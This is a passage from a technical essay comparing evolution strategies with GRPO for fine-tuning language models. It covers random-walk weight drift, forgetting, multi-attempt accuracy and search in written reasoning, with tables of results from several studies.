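Despite this, the two solutions seem to lie in one connected region. Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two models in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, and accuracy did not collapse in any of the blends. If ES had built a planner and GRPO a set of rules that used the same weights in incompatible ways, we would expect a blend to do badly. But the test is weaker than it sounds, because GRPO's model is so close to the original that blending it with the ES model is nearly the same as blending the original with the ES model. The results mainly show that the useful changes still work when they are scaled down.

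### The random walk

Most of the distance that ES covers is noise. Suppose that a weight has no effect on the score. Its random changes in the 30 copies are then unrelated to the copies' scores, but the update still adds them up:

change = (α/*N*) Σ *Z*_i ε_i

where α is the step size, *N* the number of copies, *Z*_i a copy's standardised score and ε_i its random change to that weight. The squares of the standardised scores add up to *N*, so the change has a variance of α²/*N*. Variances add over independent steps, so after *T* steps a model with *d* weights should have moved a squared distance of about

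α²*Td*/*N*

This formula has no adjustable constants. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and *N* = 30, and the model has 4.02 billion weights.

| After training on | ES steps so far | Distance predicted for ES | Distance measured for ES | Distance measured for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
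| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula predicts the distance to within 1%, even though it assumes that no weight matters. A single ES step covers about 8.7 units, several times farther than GRPO travelled in all four tasks. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that the sizes of the weight changes in most of their models looked almost the same as those of a random walk.

The formula for noise in an ES step, 1/√(1 + *d*/*N*), gives a cosine of about 0.00009 between one step and the true gradient when *d* = 4 billion and *N* = 30. Hoy and colleagues' analysis of a constant slope gives almost the same figure when the scores contain no other noise.

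Training still works because noise in one direction doesn't cancel progress in another. On a constant slope, a step moves the model up to 0.00075 along the gradient, while the noise in any single direction is typically α/√*N*, or about 0.00014. The signal along the gradient can therefore be five times larger than the noise there. The cosine is tiny only because there are four billion other directions, each with its own noise. That noise does no harm if the score hardly changes along most of them.

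### Few directions that matter

Several studies suggest that pretrained models do have this shape. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small set of numbers tunes common pretrained models about as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues showed that a small number of directions account for most of the possible improvement in reward, and that a random change has a good chance of including some movement along them. This is the same idea as Whitelam's effective rank. It may also help explain why, as Hoy and colleagues report, Sarkar and colleagues could make ES more efficient for large models with low-rank perturbations, which take far fewer numbers to describe.

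There is another reason to think the region around a pretrained model must be flat. Each perturbed copy in Hoy and colleagues' experiment was about 95 units from the original model, farther than the model itself moved in 100 training steps. If most changes of that size wrecked the model, the copies' scores would carry no useful information. The perturbations were also about 95 times larger than 1/√*d*, whereas Sarkar and colleagues' proof that ES approaches the ordinary gradient requires perturbations much smaller than 1/√*d*. So the proof doesn't guarantee that ES and GRPO follow the same gradient here.

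There is some evidence that ES and GRPO do not end at the same point along the directions that matter. Hoy and colleagues describe the ES update as the movement gradient descent would make plus a random walk. If the endpoints did match along those directions, the ES model's change after Countdown, which was about 87 units long, should contain GRPO's whole change, which had a length of 1.00. The cosine between the two changes would then be about 1/87, or 0.011. They measured 0.0001, which means ES moved only about 0.009 units in GRPO's direction. That is less than 1% of the distance GRPO covered, though roughly six times what a random walk would typically give. Hoy and colleagues consider the measured cosine consistent with their theory, because it is similar to √(*r*/*d*) if the number of directions that matter, *r*, is about 100. But they did not measure *r* independently, and that expression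 leaves out how far each method moved.

Perhaps most of GRPO's change is irrelevant to accuracy too, or perhaps ES improves the model by changing different parts of it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second possibility. In the two models it examined most closely, the largest ES changes were mainly in the attention layers and in the normalisation weights, which rescale the signals passing between layers. GRPO's largest changes were in the parts that take in words or turn the final result into words. Hoy and colleagues found that the normalisation weights also departed most from a random walk. In Llama-3.2-3B, many of them moved quickly at first and then stopped, as we would expect if the task constrains them.

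Ba and colleagues also undid the smaller ES changes, which were by far the most numerous. Accuracy on the training task stayed fairly steady until they had undone most of these changes. This agrees with the random-walk account, in which most of the movement contributes nothing.

### Forgetting and transfer

A random walk that doesn't affect the training task could still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

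The ES update rule may explain why the damage continued. ES standardises the copies' scores, which magnifies whatever differences remain between them, so its steps stay the same length even when the model has stopped improving. GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. In a longer run by Hoy and colleagues, GRPO's distance from the original model levelled off within about 50 steps while ES's kept growing, although GRPO's learning rate was also declining on a schedule.

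In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of four tasks, ES reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Forgetting under ES was much worse in a repetition with Llama-3.2-3B. After ES training on Countdown, the Llama model's accuracy on that task fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as it trained on the other three. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. The Llama results come from a single run of each method.

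ES also changed the model's answers more than GRPO did on tasks the model wasn't currently training on. Averaged over three runs, its effect on those tasks was 53% as large as its effect on the current one, compared with 23% for GRPO, but the ES figure varied widely between runs.

Some of this spillover was helpful. Chemistry accuracy rose from about 64% to 69% before ES training reached that task, and training on Countdown alone raised mathematics accuracy by three or four points. GRPO produced little improvement on tasks it had not yet reached. This seems to modestly support the idea that scoring whole systems favours general abilities. But BoolQ did not benefit, and Countdown and mathematics both require the answer in the same kind of box, so part of the gain in mathematics could come from learning the format. GRPO did show some transfer from later tasks to an earlier one, since its average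 mathematics accuracy rose from 69.8% just after training on mathematics to 74.3% after two further tasks. Results varied by several points between runs, so none of these comparisons is very secure.

Ba and colleagues dispute that ES has to cause forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet performance on tasks outside the training set generally held up. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on a small training set. Overfitting could also explain the results of Hoy and colleagues, who also used only 200 examples per task. But Hoy and colleagues found clear damage with 300 steps per task and much less with 100, which a growing random walk would also produce. Varying the number of examples and the number of steps separately would help distinguish these explanations.

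### One attempt or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues' main finding concerns the range of problems a model can solve if it gets several attempts. They gave the two methods equal computation and trained three models on school mathematics problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, the averages over six tests were:

| | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 44.1% | 78.6% |
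| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO increased the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt, but slightly reduced the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts. ES improved the single-attempt result less than GRPO did, but it increased the share solved within 32 attempts. The two methods ranked the same way on a fourth model, trained on harder mathematics, although GRPO also increased the share that model solved within 32 attempts.

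Ba and colleagues base their explanation on the differences between perturbed copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If each makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. If a single model that succeeds 50% of the time makes two attempts, the chance is 75%. A varied population is therefore more likely to find a right answer than a uniform one with the same average success rate. However, training ends with one model, and their proof that the benefit carries over to it holds only under certain conditions.

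GRPO's loss of range fits the earlier calculation, in which a policy gradient widened the lead of whichever successful policy was already most common. If a model rarely used planning to solve certain problems, GRPO might replace it with a familiar rule, while ES might keep it. But an evolution strategy with small perturbations follows the same average slope, so it should have this tendency too. ES may have narrowed the model less partly because it had improved the model's success on a single attempt by less.

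### Search in the written answers

Search should help with the Countdown task, and a model can search in writing. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the 3B Qwen model, after 400 ES steps, had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It tried one expression after another, compared each result with the target, and stopped at 49 − (73 − 41). The model was carrying out, in text, the loop of proposing and evaluating that the 2025 essay considered hard for gradient descent to build. But it evaluated poorly. Its first attempt, 49 + 41 − 73, also equals 17, but it miscalculated the result as 7 and moved on.

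In their Sudoku example, by contrast, the tuned model filled the grid one row at a time without trying any alternatives. For each row it listed the missing numbers, then put them in the right order without explaining how it chose the order. Elimination is enough to fill every empty square in that puzzle, so local rules could have solved it. The same kind of feedback thus produced a model that searches in one task and a model that apparently doesn't in another, as we would expect from the 2019 argument about tasks.

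These are single examples, and accuracy, weight distances and success over many attempts can't show whether ES makes models search more than GRPO does. Researchers could test this by forbidding multiplication in Countdown after training and seeing which version adapts. They could also look for plans in the models' internal activity, as others did with the Sokoban networks.

Even a clear difference between the ES and GRPO models would show only how each method modifies an existing network, because pretraining by gradient descent had already taught these models arithmetic and how to reason in writing. A few hundred steps of ES, each guided by 30 scores, could hardly have built those abilities from random weights. If the ES and GRPO models shared some mechanisms for search, these would most likely have come from pretraining.
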